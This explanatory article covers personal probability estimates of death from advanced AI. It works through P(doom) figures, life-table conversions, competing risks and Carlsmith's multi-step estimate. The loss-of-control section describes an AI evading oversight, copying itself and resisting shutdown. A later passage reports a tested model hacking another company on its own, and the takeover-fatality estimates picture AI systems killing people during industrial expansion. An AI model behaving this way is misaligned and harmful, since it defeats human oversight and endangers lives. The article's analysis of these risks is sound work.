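# Personal probability estimates of death from advanced AI and how they are elicited

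## What it means to give a probability of dying from AI

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) give a percentage for how likely they think AI is to kill them, or to kill everyone. For years they shared these numbers mostly with each other. In September 2026, a resignation brought one of these estimates to the general public.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic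 (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was right about the belief. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote, referring to the chance that AI kills all humans. In a follow-up, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes in full, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

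Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by September 10. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that a very similar 2024 resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million. He warns against taking the difference as a sign that Coxon had the better case, because people find a claim more plausible when they see it repeatedly, whether or not it is true.

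Many of those millions took the posts as a safety warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reading the posts as an admission that the company was building a weapon of mass destruction. Others saw advertising. Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. That reading fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his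 Anthropic equity vested, but it is harder to rule out for people who stayed.

Axios explains that inside the companies, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Hubinger offered his figure as a personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has given a range of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is reporting a gut feeling. Hubinger's 10% is not a measurement, but it does express sincere alarm. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger.

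### How AI could kill on this scale

People who give these numbers usually have two scenarios in mind. One is misuse, in which a capable AI system helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or attack infrastructure on a scale no human team could manage. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and prevents them from correcting it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes such a system evading oversight, copying itself and resisting attempts to shut it down. It could then use the same weapons as a human attacker. Recursive self-improvement matters in this scenario because it might produce very capable systems faster than people could understand or contain them.

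Few of those sounding the alarm think that today's models could do this. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Models would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods and at hiding what they do. Some of this behavior has already appeared. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A break-in is far less serious than mass death, and some specialists doubt that AI will progress from one to the other. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects self-improvement to be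 limited by human bottlenecks and the models' own weaknesses. He considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

### A probability for something that can happen only once

Most people encounter probabilities of death in insurance and medicine, where they come from counting deaths. A life table lists, for each age, the share of people reaching that age who die within a year. If 100,000 people reach the age of 40 and 200 of them die before turning 41, the table shows 0.2% for that age, and anyone who checks the death records will get the same figure.

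AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasts this with plane crashes, whose probability can be estimated from more than a century of aviation data, and calls Hubinger's number "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) similarly points to epidemiologists during COVID, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology.

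Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. Suppose a bag holds ten balls, one of them red. A person whose subjective probability for an event is 10% is as confident that the event will happen as that a blind draw will produce the red ball. If they were offered a prize that depended on one or the other, they would not mind which. If they would rather it depended on the ball, their probability for the event is below 10%, and if they would rather it depended on the event, their probability is above 10%. Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, so in that case the bag serves only as a scale. The event does not have to be repeatable. For example, a patient can be 10% confident of dying in an operation that no surgeon has tried before.

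Subjective probabilities still have to obey rules. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening must give it a 90% chance of not happening, and must revise these numbers after seeing evidence that is more likely under one possibility than the other. The rules do not set a starting probability, so two people can follow all of them and still reach very different estimates.

A probability of dying from AI is also hard to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand different days has done well if it rains on about a hundred of them. But extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to check the forecast if it did. If people are still alive in 2036, that will be compatible with forecasts of both 1% and 50%, though it will somewhat favor the lower one.

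Estimates of the probability of dying from AI depend more on judgment than estimates from a life table do, but both depend on it. A life table summarizes past deaths. Applying its 0.2% figure to a living 40-year-old requires assuming that next year will resemble the years in the table and that this person resembles the people in it. A doctor who knows the person has a heart condition will set that figure aside. Still, the life-table estimate is based on a large number of recorded deaths, whereas the AI estimate is based almost entirely on judgment.

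Gold accepts that technical people can use such numbers to compare and update their beliefs. He objects to announcing them because the public will assume that a percentage from an alignment lead is based on expertise and evidence, and he asks people at AI companies to give warnings without numbers. He is probably right about how the public would interpret the numbers, but warnings without them can be vague. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, said in the same week that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A reader cannot tell whether he meant 2% or 40%. A number expresses a belief more precisely than an adjective, but readers still have to judge how much weight the belief deserves.

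Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so someone who thinks the probability is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both have written it. Much of the commentary dropped the "more than" and reported it as 10% or "one in ten".

When a survey summarizes many people's estimates, the result can depend heavily on whether it reports the median or the mean. If five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median, or middle value when the estimates are in order, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 20%. The 82% estimate pulls the mean up to four times the median. If that estimate were 42% instead, the mean would fall to 12% and the median would still be 5%.

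Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Journalists often write "odds of 10%" when they mean a probability of 10%.

### Where the term P(doom) came from

Insiders call estimates like Hubinger's P(doom), from the mathematical notation in which P means "the probability of". The earliest reported use is from May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler wrote "p(doom)" in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, gives the same year and attributes the first use to a Boston programmer.

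Despite the term's later reputation, Tyler was a skeptic, and his comment was about predictions of the end of the world in general, with no special focus on AI. He asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that they were seeking attention or that fear was good marketing. Wendy Hall voiced the same suspicion in 2026, but it dates from the term's first use.

AI researchers and forum regulars adopted the term as shorthand and narrowed it to AI. Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, says it was once a dark joke. It came into wider use in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. By that December the general press was explaining it to readers, as in Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023). The Coxon episode brought it to a far larger audience but also introduced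 some errors. L'Express, for example, attributes the 10% estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

### Four outcomes and a date

P(doom) now means a person's subjective probability that AI brings about a catastrophe for humanity. Speakers differ on which catastrophe. A number that someone quotes about death from AI may refer to any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What has to happen | What it leaves open |
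|---|---|---|
| One's own death | AI kills this particular person, directly or through someone who uses it | Nearly everyone else may survive |
| Death of most people | More than half of the people alive die | Any given person may be among the survivors |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | Nothing, for anyone alive at the time |
| Loss of control without mass death | AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes | How people live afterwards, and for how long |

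The probabilities of some of these outcomes constrain each other. Extinction cannot be more probable than the death of most people by the same date, because extinction includes the death of most people. One's own death can result from a much smaller event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. Loss of control is logically separate from the other three. Terrorists could kill billions with an engineered virus while no AI system controlled anything, and an AI system could take permanent control while people went on living under it.

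Speakers often switch between these outcomes. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and wrote in support of Coxon that AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets include futures that people survive. Researchers call the wider category existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and added that in that case "most people could die". Loss of control and mass death have separate probabilities here, both conditional on building superintelligence without better alignment. Chivers's article nonetheless reports Christiano's warning about loss of control under a headline about extinction.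 Lambert, who thinks little of the whole debate, credits Hubinger with at least being clear when he says "kill all humans".

A probability of dying from AI depends on the period it covers as well as the outcome. Suppose someone gives every decade a 10% chance of extinction, provided that people have survived until then. This person will answer 10% when asked about the next ten years and 41% when asked about the next fifty, since the chance of surviving five such decades is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The same belief can therefore produce answers that seem to come from an optimist and a pessimist.

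Deadlines also get lost in retelling. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later gives it as "by 2030". If Hubinger thought the risk was spread evenly over the ten years, his minimum estimate through the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. If he thought, as Coxon does, that the next few years are the dangerous ones, it could be close to the full 10%. It is unclear from his post which he thought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He specified neither an outcome nor a date, so readers cannot tell from the two figures whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger.

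## From a risk to humanity to one person's chance of death

Hubinger's figure was for everyone dying, so a person who accepts it can read it almost directly as a minimum for their own chance of dying from AI in the next decade. Few other published figures can be read this way. Many cover outcomes that most people would survive, and some cover periods so long that an older reader would probably die of something else first. To convert such a figure into a personal AI risk (the probability that AI kills a particular person by a stated date or age), a reader has to multiply the probability of each bad outcome by the share of people it would kill, spread the result over the years, and allow for other causes of death.

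### The share of people who die

Suppose someone sees a 4% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity, and a separate 2% chance of extinction. For a person picked at random, the pandemic contributes 4% × 25%, or 1%, and extinction contributes 2% × 100%, or 2%. The total is 3%. In general, if the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and kill shares s₁, s₂ and so on of the people alive, then

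personal risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The outcomes must not overlap. If the 4% already included the pandemics that end in extinction, the sum would count those deaths twice.

The formula gives the average person's risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so the average applies to each person, but a smaller catastrophe would hit some people much harder than others. A war fought with AI weapons might kill most of the people in one city and nobody on a distant island. Small disasters add little to the average risk. An attack that was certain to kill a million people would raise it by about 1 in 8,000.

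Paul Christiano, whose warning in September 2026 carried no number, had published a whole set of them in 2023. He separated AI takeover, a lasting loss of control to AI systems, from the death of most people within ten years of building powerful AI. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete. He put takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most people die, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future. His figures fit together like this:

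| | AI takeover | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people die | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Most people survive, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Total | 22% | 24% | 46% |

Christiano put the chance of a bad future at 46% and the chance that most people die at 20%. In more than half of his bad futures, most people survive, but under AI rule or in a permanent dystopia created by humans. Reading the 46% as a chance of dying would therefore more than double his estimate. By "most" he meant more than half, and he considered the 20% fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die on average, so it can serve as the personal risk of someone who is alive when powerful AI arrives.

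The share of the 20% attributable to AI depends on what counts as the cause. The 9% in the middle column covers causes such as more destructive wars and terrorism, some a direct result of AI and others part of the rapid change that follows it. Christiano said he would not describe all such deaths as "from AI", so a strict count would start from the 11%.

He also told readers not to rely on any of these estimates. He said they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might give 50% for something one day and 33% or 66% another day without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. The estimates reflect what he believed in 2023, and it is unclear from his 2026 statement whether they have since risen or fallen.

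Christiano estimates that half of AI takeovers would kill most people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses a longer argument to reach a similar figure. Its guess is that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people on average and cause extinction about 25% of the time.

The largest part of that estimate concerns industrial expansion. AI systems with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would probably kill people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AI systems well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very faint preference for human survival might be enough. The author thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, with roughly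 a 20% chance that it fails to save people because the AI systems are impatient, locked in a race with each other, or never get around to it. After some adjustments, this leaves a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. An active wish to kill people adds about 4 percentage points, and killing in the course of seizing power adds about 5, which brings extinction to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the author expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 points and brings one person's chance of death to about half.

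The definition of "death" includes altering someone's mind beyond recognition without consent, and extinction counts if it happens up to 300 years after the takeover, so the estimate is not well suited to a calculation for 2050.

Other people who have worked through the same question expect many more deaths. One reader put the chance that an AI would care about people even slightly at 10% to 15% at most. Another expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, but thought a death toll of around half was unlikely. He reasoned that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them. He compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

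For one person's risk, though, only the average share of people killed matters. A 50% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one, is as dangerous to an individual as the certain death of a random half of humanity. The average could be 50% even if the airliner comparison is right. It rises to 89% only if total extermination is much more likely than survival, which is the point in dispute. With Christiano's 22% for takeover, a 50% average gives a personal risk of 11%, and an 89% average gives nearly 20%.

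### From a total to a yearly risk

Life tables give the probability of dying at each year of age, so comparing them with an estimate for a decade or a century requires converting that estimate to a yearly one. The yearly figure, called a hazard, is the probability that someone alive at the start of a given year will die during it.

If a person has a 10% chance of dying from AI over ten years, with the same hazard h each year, their chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − h)^10, which has to equal 90%. So h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because each year's hazard applies only to people who survived the earlier years.

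*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives Americans' probability of dying from any cause at each age. The table below compares these figures with the 1.05%.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year, all causes | AI hazard of 1.05% as a multiple of this | Chance of dying within ten years, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09% | 11 | 1.2% |
| 40 | 0.22% | 4.8 | 2.8% |
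| 65 | 1.27% | 0.8 | 16.7% |

A 25-year-old who believed the 10% estimate would have to consider AI eleven times as dangerous as all other causes of death combined. Together, the two risks come to about 1.14% a year, roughly the mortality of a 63-year-old. For a 65-year-old, the same AI risk would nearly double an already substantial risk of death, but other causes would remain the greater danger. The annual risk from other causes passes the 1.05% from AI at about age 60 for men and 66 for women.

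Spreading the risk evenly over the decade only simplifies the calculation. Most people who give these figures worry about future models, so they would put little of the risk in the next year. If the whole 10% fell in the second half of the decade, the hazard would be zero for the first five years and about 2.1% a year for the next five.

Assuming the same annual hazard in later years can also be wrong. A hazard of 1.05% a year for forty years gives a cumulative risk of 34%. But Christiano thought almost all the takeover risk fell within ten years of building powerful AI. For someone who shares that view, the hazard rises around the time such systems arrive and then drops, so the risk in that period may be most of the lifetime risk.

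### Dying of something else first

Someone who dies of a heart attack in 2031 cannot die in an AI catastrophe in 2035. Medical statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. Hinchliffe and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, analyze this problem in 38,544 women with breast cancer, many of whom were old enough that heart disease might kill them first.

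Their formula adds up the deaths from one cause over time, counting at each moment only the people whom no cause has yet killed. Written for AI and everything else, it is

```
C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_AI(u) · exp( −∫₀ᵘ [h_AI(v) + h_other(v)] dv ) du
```

Here C(t) is the probability that AI has killed the person by time t, and the two h terms are the hazards from AI and from all other causes, treated as rates that can change continuously. The exponential is the probability of still being alive at time u. With yearly figures, a spreadsheet can do the same job:

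```
AI deaths by year n  =  a₁ + a₂·L₂ + a₃·L₃ + … + aₙ·Lₙ
L for any year       =  the product of (1 − a)(1 − d) over all earlier years
```

In this version, a is the AI hazard in a given year, d is the life-table probability of dying of other causes, and L is the chance of being alive when the year begins.

This adjustment makes little difference for the young when applied to the 1.05% hazard and the American life table. A 25-year-old's ten-year risk of death from AI falls from 10% to 9.95%, and a 40-year-old's falls to 9.9%. The risk is 9.3% at 65 and 6.4% at 85, when more than two thirds of people die within ten years anyway.

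Without the correction, the 10% describes a world in which only AI can kill anyone. Hinchliffe and Lambert point out that even this reading holds only if the causes of death are independent, and that in many situations they are not. Deaths from AI are probably not independent of deaths from other causes. AI systems that speed up medical research would reduce cancer deaths in the same years that they made a catastrophe possible. A catastrophe that destroyed the supply of insulin would kill people with diabetes, and anyone calculating the risk would have to decide whether to count those deaths as caused by AI.

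The same method gives the share of a person's risk of early death that comes from AI. This is the probability that AI has killed the person by a given date, divided by the probability that they have died of any cause by then. The share can be high even when both probabilities are low, which led to a long argument in 2022.

### "My most likely reason to die young"

The pseudonymous writer AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022) compared AI with every other possible cause of death for a 23-year-old man in the United Kingdom over the next 30 years. The writer published the comparison, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, to protest against treating AI safety as a concern only for people who care about distant generations, and to show that the danger applied to people already alive.

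The calculation had three inputs. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines gave the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would arrive in each year. Joseph Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI gave a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. British life tables gave the chance of dying from other causes. The author's chance of dying by 2052 was 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from everything else, so AI accounted for 41% of the 9.0% total. The 3.7% implies that AGI had about a 47% chance of arriving by then, since 47% of 7.9% is 3.7%.

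The writer nostalgebraist found a mistake in the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet excluded people who had already died when calculating each year's natural deaths, but not when calculating AI deaths, so it counted some people as killed by AI after they had died of other causes. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied, correctly, that the correction hardly mattered with such small numbers. Since other causes kill only 5.3% of people over the period, the correction can remove at most about 5.3% of the AI deaths. That would lower the 3.7% to 3.5% and the 41% to about 40%.

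nostalgebraist's other objection was more serious. Dying young is unlikely even on the post's assumptions, and people who do die young naturally tend to die of the things that kill the young. The same arithmetic makes buses look far more important than Alzheimer's disease, yet it gives nobody a reason to worry more about buses. The 41% would be the right number to act on only for a person who valued every year until 2052 equally and placed no value on any year after it.

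The author largely conceded this, having already written that the result was "juiced up heavily" by looking only at early deaths. Over a long enough period, the chance of dying from other causes approaches 100%, while the chance of dying from AI can never exceed 7.9% with these inputs. But the author added that an early death is a greater loss. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, while a young person who avoids being hit by a bus may have 60 years left. This is a good reason to weight deaths by years of life lost, but not to ignore every death after 2052, so it does little to support the 41% figure.

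Another reader questioned the 7.9%. Carlsmith was estimating existential catastrophe, and was mainly concerned that humanity would lose power to AI systems, which could happen without everybody dying. The post had not multiplied by the share of people who die. If half of people die in such a catastrophe, as in Redwood Research's estimate for takeover, the AI risk falls from 3.7% to about 1.9% and its share of early deaths from 41% to about 26%. However, a reader pointed out that Carlsmith had more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 since first sharing the report. Doubling the probability and halving the share killed would leave the AI risk at about 3.7%.

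The result also depended on which other causes of death were counted. The life tables included no deaths from nuclear war because there had been no nuclear war in the years they covered. One reader assumed a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with a 50% chance that it would kill a given person in Britain. Over 30 years, that gives a person about a 5.7% chance of dying in a nuclear war, which is higher than the chance of dying from all the ordinary causes together. Including it would reduce AI's share of early deaths to about 25%. Other estimates of the nuclear risk are much lower. The author accepted the point and added a warning that the post should not be used to argue for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophes.

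The longest dispute was about error bars. A critic said it was misleading to put a guess on the same chart as figures from counted deaths. If the AI figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, it might be anywhere from 0.37% to 37%, and AI's share of early deaths might range from about 6% to 87%. The critic thought nobody could say on that evidence that AI was the most likely cause.

The author answered that the life-table figure was uncertain too, since using it for the next 30 years assumes no new pandemic, major war or great medical advance. The author also asked what an error bar around a probability could mean. A length has a true value that a measurement can miss, but a subjective probability already expresses uncertainty, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the "real" answer to be 0.5% or 50% instead of 5%. The author's best interpretation was that the range might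 describe what a person would think after studying the matter for much longer.

On that interpretation, the critic's range describes a person who expects that long study would bring their estimate to 0.37%, 3.7% or 37%. If they think each is equally likely, their probability today should be the average of the three, which is 13.7%. AI's share of early deaths then rises to 72%. Wide error bars do not make a small probability safe to ignore, because the estimate could rise much further than it could fall. But the critic was right that the estimate is very uncertain, which the headline hid. A person who expects their estimate to change that much should treat it as tentative and be willing to spend time or money on better information before acting on it. No amount of study would change the life-table figure nearly as much.

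The author's own guess was higher than the one in the post, with a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI and a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2040. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% risk by 2040 alone, more than twice the risk of death from all ordinary causes up to 2052.

### A simulated lifetime

In 2023 another pseudonymous writer extended the method to cover a whole life, including the possibility that AI would make that life much longer. The model follows an American born in 2001. Each year the person may die at the rate in the US life table for men. At some point AGI arrives, on a date drawn from a distribution with a median of 2034, which the writer fitted to predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. AGI then either kills everyone or does not, and the odds of survival improve the later it comes. If people survive, there is an 80% chance that they eventually solve aging, after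 an average wait of five years. Repeating this with many random draws gave five endings:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before people solve aging | 1% |
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |

For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were dying from AGI and getting the chance of an indefinitely long life. The writer called these assumptions relatively pessimistic and ran the model again with milder ones. In the second run, AGI was three times as far away, with a median arrival date of 2056. The chance that it would kill everyone fell steadily from 15% if it arrived in 2023 to 1% if it arrived in 2060. Under these assumptions, most people's chance of dying from AGI stayed between 1% and 4%.

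Both changes lower the chance that AGI kills everyone once it arrives. In the first run, the person has a 90% chance of living to see AGI and a 35% chance of dying from it, so their chance of dying from AGI if they live to see it is about 39%. Under the milder assumptions, an AGI that arrived in 2034 would have about a 6.7% chance of killing everyone, roughly a sixth of the first run's figure. Moving its arrival to 2056 lowers that chance about another fivefold, to about 1.3%.

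The later date lowers the risk mainly because the writer assumed that people use the extra years to make AGI safer. The chance of dying from something else first lowers it only slightly. In the 2024 tables from Arias and colleagues, only about 9% of 22-year-old men die before reaching 55, the age this person would be when AGI arrives in 2056. Someone who thinks that safety work will stall, or that competition between companies will cancel it out, could accept the 2056 date and still get a risk several times higher.

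In the model, AGI kills everybody or nobody, so the table leaves out Christiano's futures in which AI takes over and most people live. One reader called the five-year wait for a cure for aging wildly optimistic, since testing a treatment for aging requires waiting for people to age. A longer wait would reduce the 43% but would not change the 35%, because in the model AGI either kills the person or does not before the search for a cure begins.

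### A calculation with 2026 figures

In the more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert on the panel gave a 5% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. A global catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The forecast does not specify how far above 10% the death toll would be, which is the most important missing information for estimating one person's risk.

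The table below uses four possible values for the share of people killed. Each calculation multiplies the 5% by that share, spreads the result evenly over the 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, and then uses the American life table to allow for deaths from other causes.

| Share of people the catastrophe kills | AI hazard per year | Risk by 2050 for someone aged 25 | Aged 40 | Aged 65 |
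|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.05% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.11% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.21% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

The share of people killed changes a person's chance of dying from AI tenfold, while age changes it by less than a quarter, even though about 65% of 65-year-olds die of other causes within 24 years. In the bottom row, the yearly hazard from AI is about the same as a 40-year-old's risk of dying from everything else. In the top row, it is less than a quarter of a 25-year-old's risk of dying from everything else.

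Age makes a much bigger difference to the kind of statistic the 2022 post reported. If the catastrophe kills everyone, AI accounts for about 53% of a 25-year-old's chance of dying by 2050 and about 6% of a 65-year-old's. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the 25-year-old's share falls to 10%. A young person who accepts the same 5% forecast could therefore call AI either their most likely cause of dying young or a minor one, depending on how many people they expect the catastrophe to kill.

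The top row is a lower limit because an event must kill more than 10% of people to count. Someone who thinks half of such catastrophes would kill 20% of humanity and half would kill everyone should use the average, 60%, which gives a risk of 3% before allowing for other causes.

The 5% also depends on rapid progress. If progress is slow, the panel's median for 2050 is 1%. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely would start from 3%. Multiplying that by an average of 60% killed gives a personal risk of 1.8% by 2050. That is just under 0.08% a year, slightly less than a 25-year-old American's yearly chance of dying from any cause.

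## How people reason their way to a number

Every calculation in the previous section started from somebody's estimate of the danger to humanity. Some people make this estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Others consider how likely each possible way of preventing one is to fail. Many then adjust the result toward other people's estimates, and some skip the arithmetic and give a number that feels right.

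### Multiplying a chain of conditions

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the source of the 7.9% in the 2022 comparison of causes of death. Carlsmith broke the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so the chance that all six are true is the product of these probabilities.

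| Claim about the world by 2070 | Chance if the claims above are true | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
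| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the final estimate the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he was much less sure how difficult that would be to achieve. On the fifth claim, he noted that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is much less severe than humanity losing control of its future. People might start acting sensibly after damage on that scale, though he was far from certain that they would.

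He rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six claims. Using the lowest and highest figures he found plausible, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can explain only part of the increase. Even if the systems in the first claim were certain to exist by 2070, multiplying the other five figures would give only 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about a later step or about catastrophes outside the chain.

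Critics of this method say it produces low numbers whatever the subject. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the problem with an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he should have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. The original 2% may have been reasonable. Silver probably went wrong in the later stages, where he did not allow for how much he would learn about Trump and the voters if Trump passed the first four.

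Suppose a jar holds beans of a single color, equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing three blue beans in a row is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the other two must be as well. Someone who treats the draws as independent would multiply three chances of one third and get 1 in 27. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. In Carlsmith's chain, if AI systems have caused $1 trillion of damage, people have probably already ignored a series of smaller accidents. Someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine that world, with its bad institutions, rather than the present one.

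Arbital lists other faults that push the product down. People avoid probabilities near 100% because they sound overconfident. If ten things have to happen, and each has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is 60%, but a cautious person who writes 80% each time will get 11%. Skeptics are tempted to add more stages, and everyone tends to forget that an outcome can happen without all the listed steps. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage, so the sixth never took place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, called the approach "a doomed methodology" and advised people not to use it.

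Reviews of Carlsmith's report show signs of the problem. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave figures for the six steps that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. A group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, gave median answers that multiply to 0.2% and an overall estimate of 1%. These gaps don't prove that the chain is biased, because reviewers may have been thinking of catastrophes that the six steps leave out, and the medians for each step need not multiply to the median overall estimate.

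Carlsmith anticipated the objection and replied that some outcomes do depend on many conditions, which a person who estimates the conclusion directly can easily overlook. A bias in one method also does not show that another method is better. To test his figures, he rewrote the argument with three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

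A chain of conditions can also produce a high number. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied seven conditions to get its title figure. To test whether the framework was a trick that forces a low answer, the paper applied the same conditions to the year 2100 and got about 41%. That total requires an average of 88% per step, compared with about 52% for a total of 1%. Having many steps therefore doesn't guarantee a low total, provided the person is willing to assign high probabilities where they are warranted.

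Other routes to catastrophe exist, so that part of the objection still stands. Carlsmith agreed, and described his result as a lower bound for that reason.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive advanced AI. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any systems that would do so (oversight).

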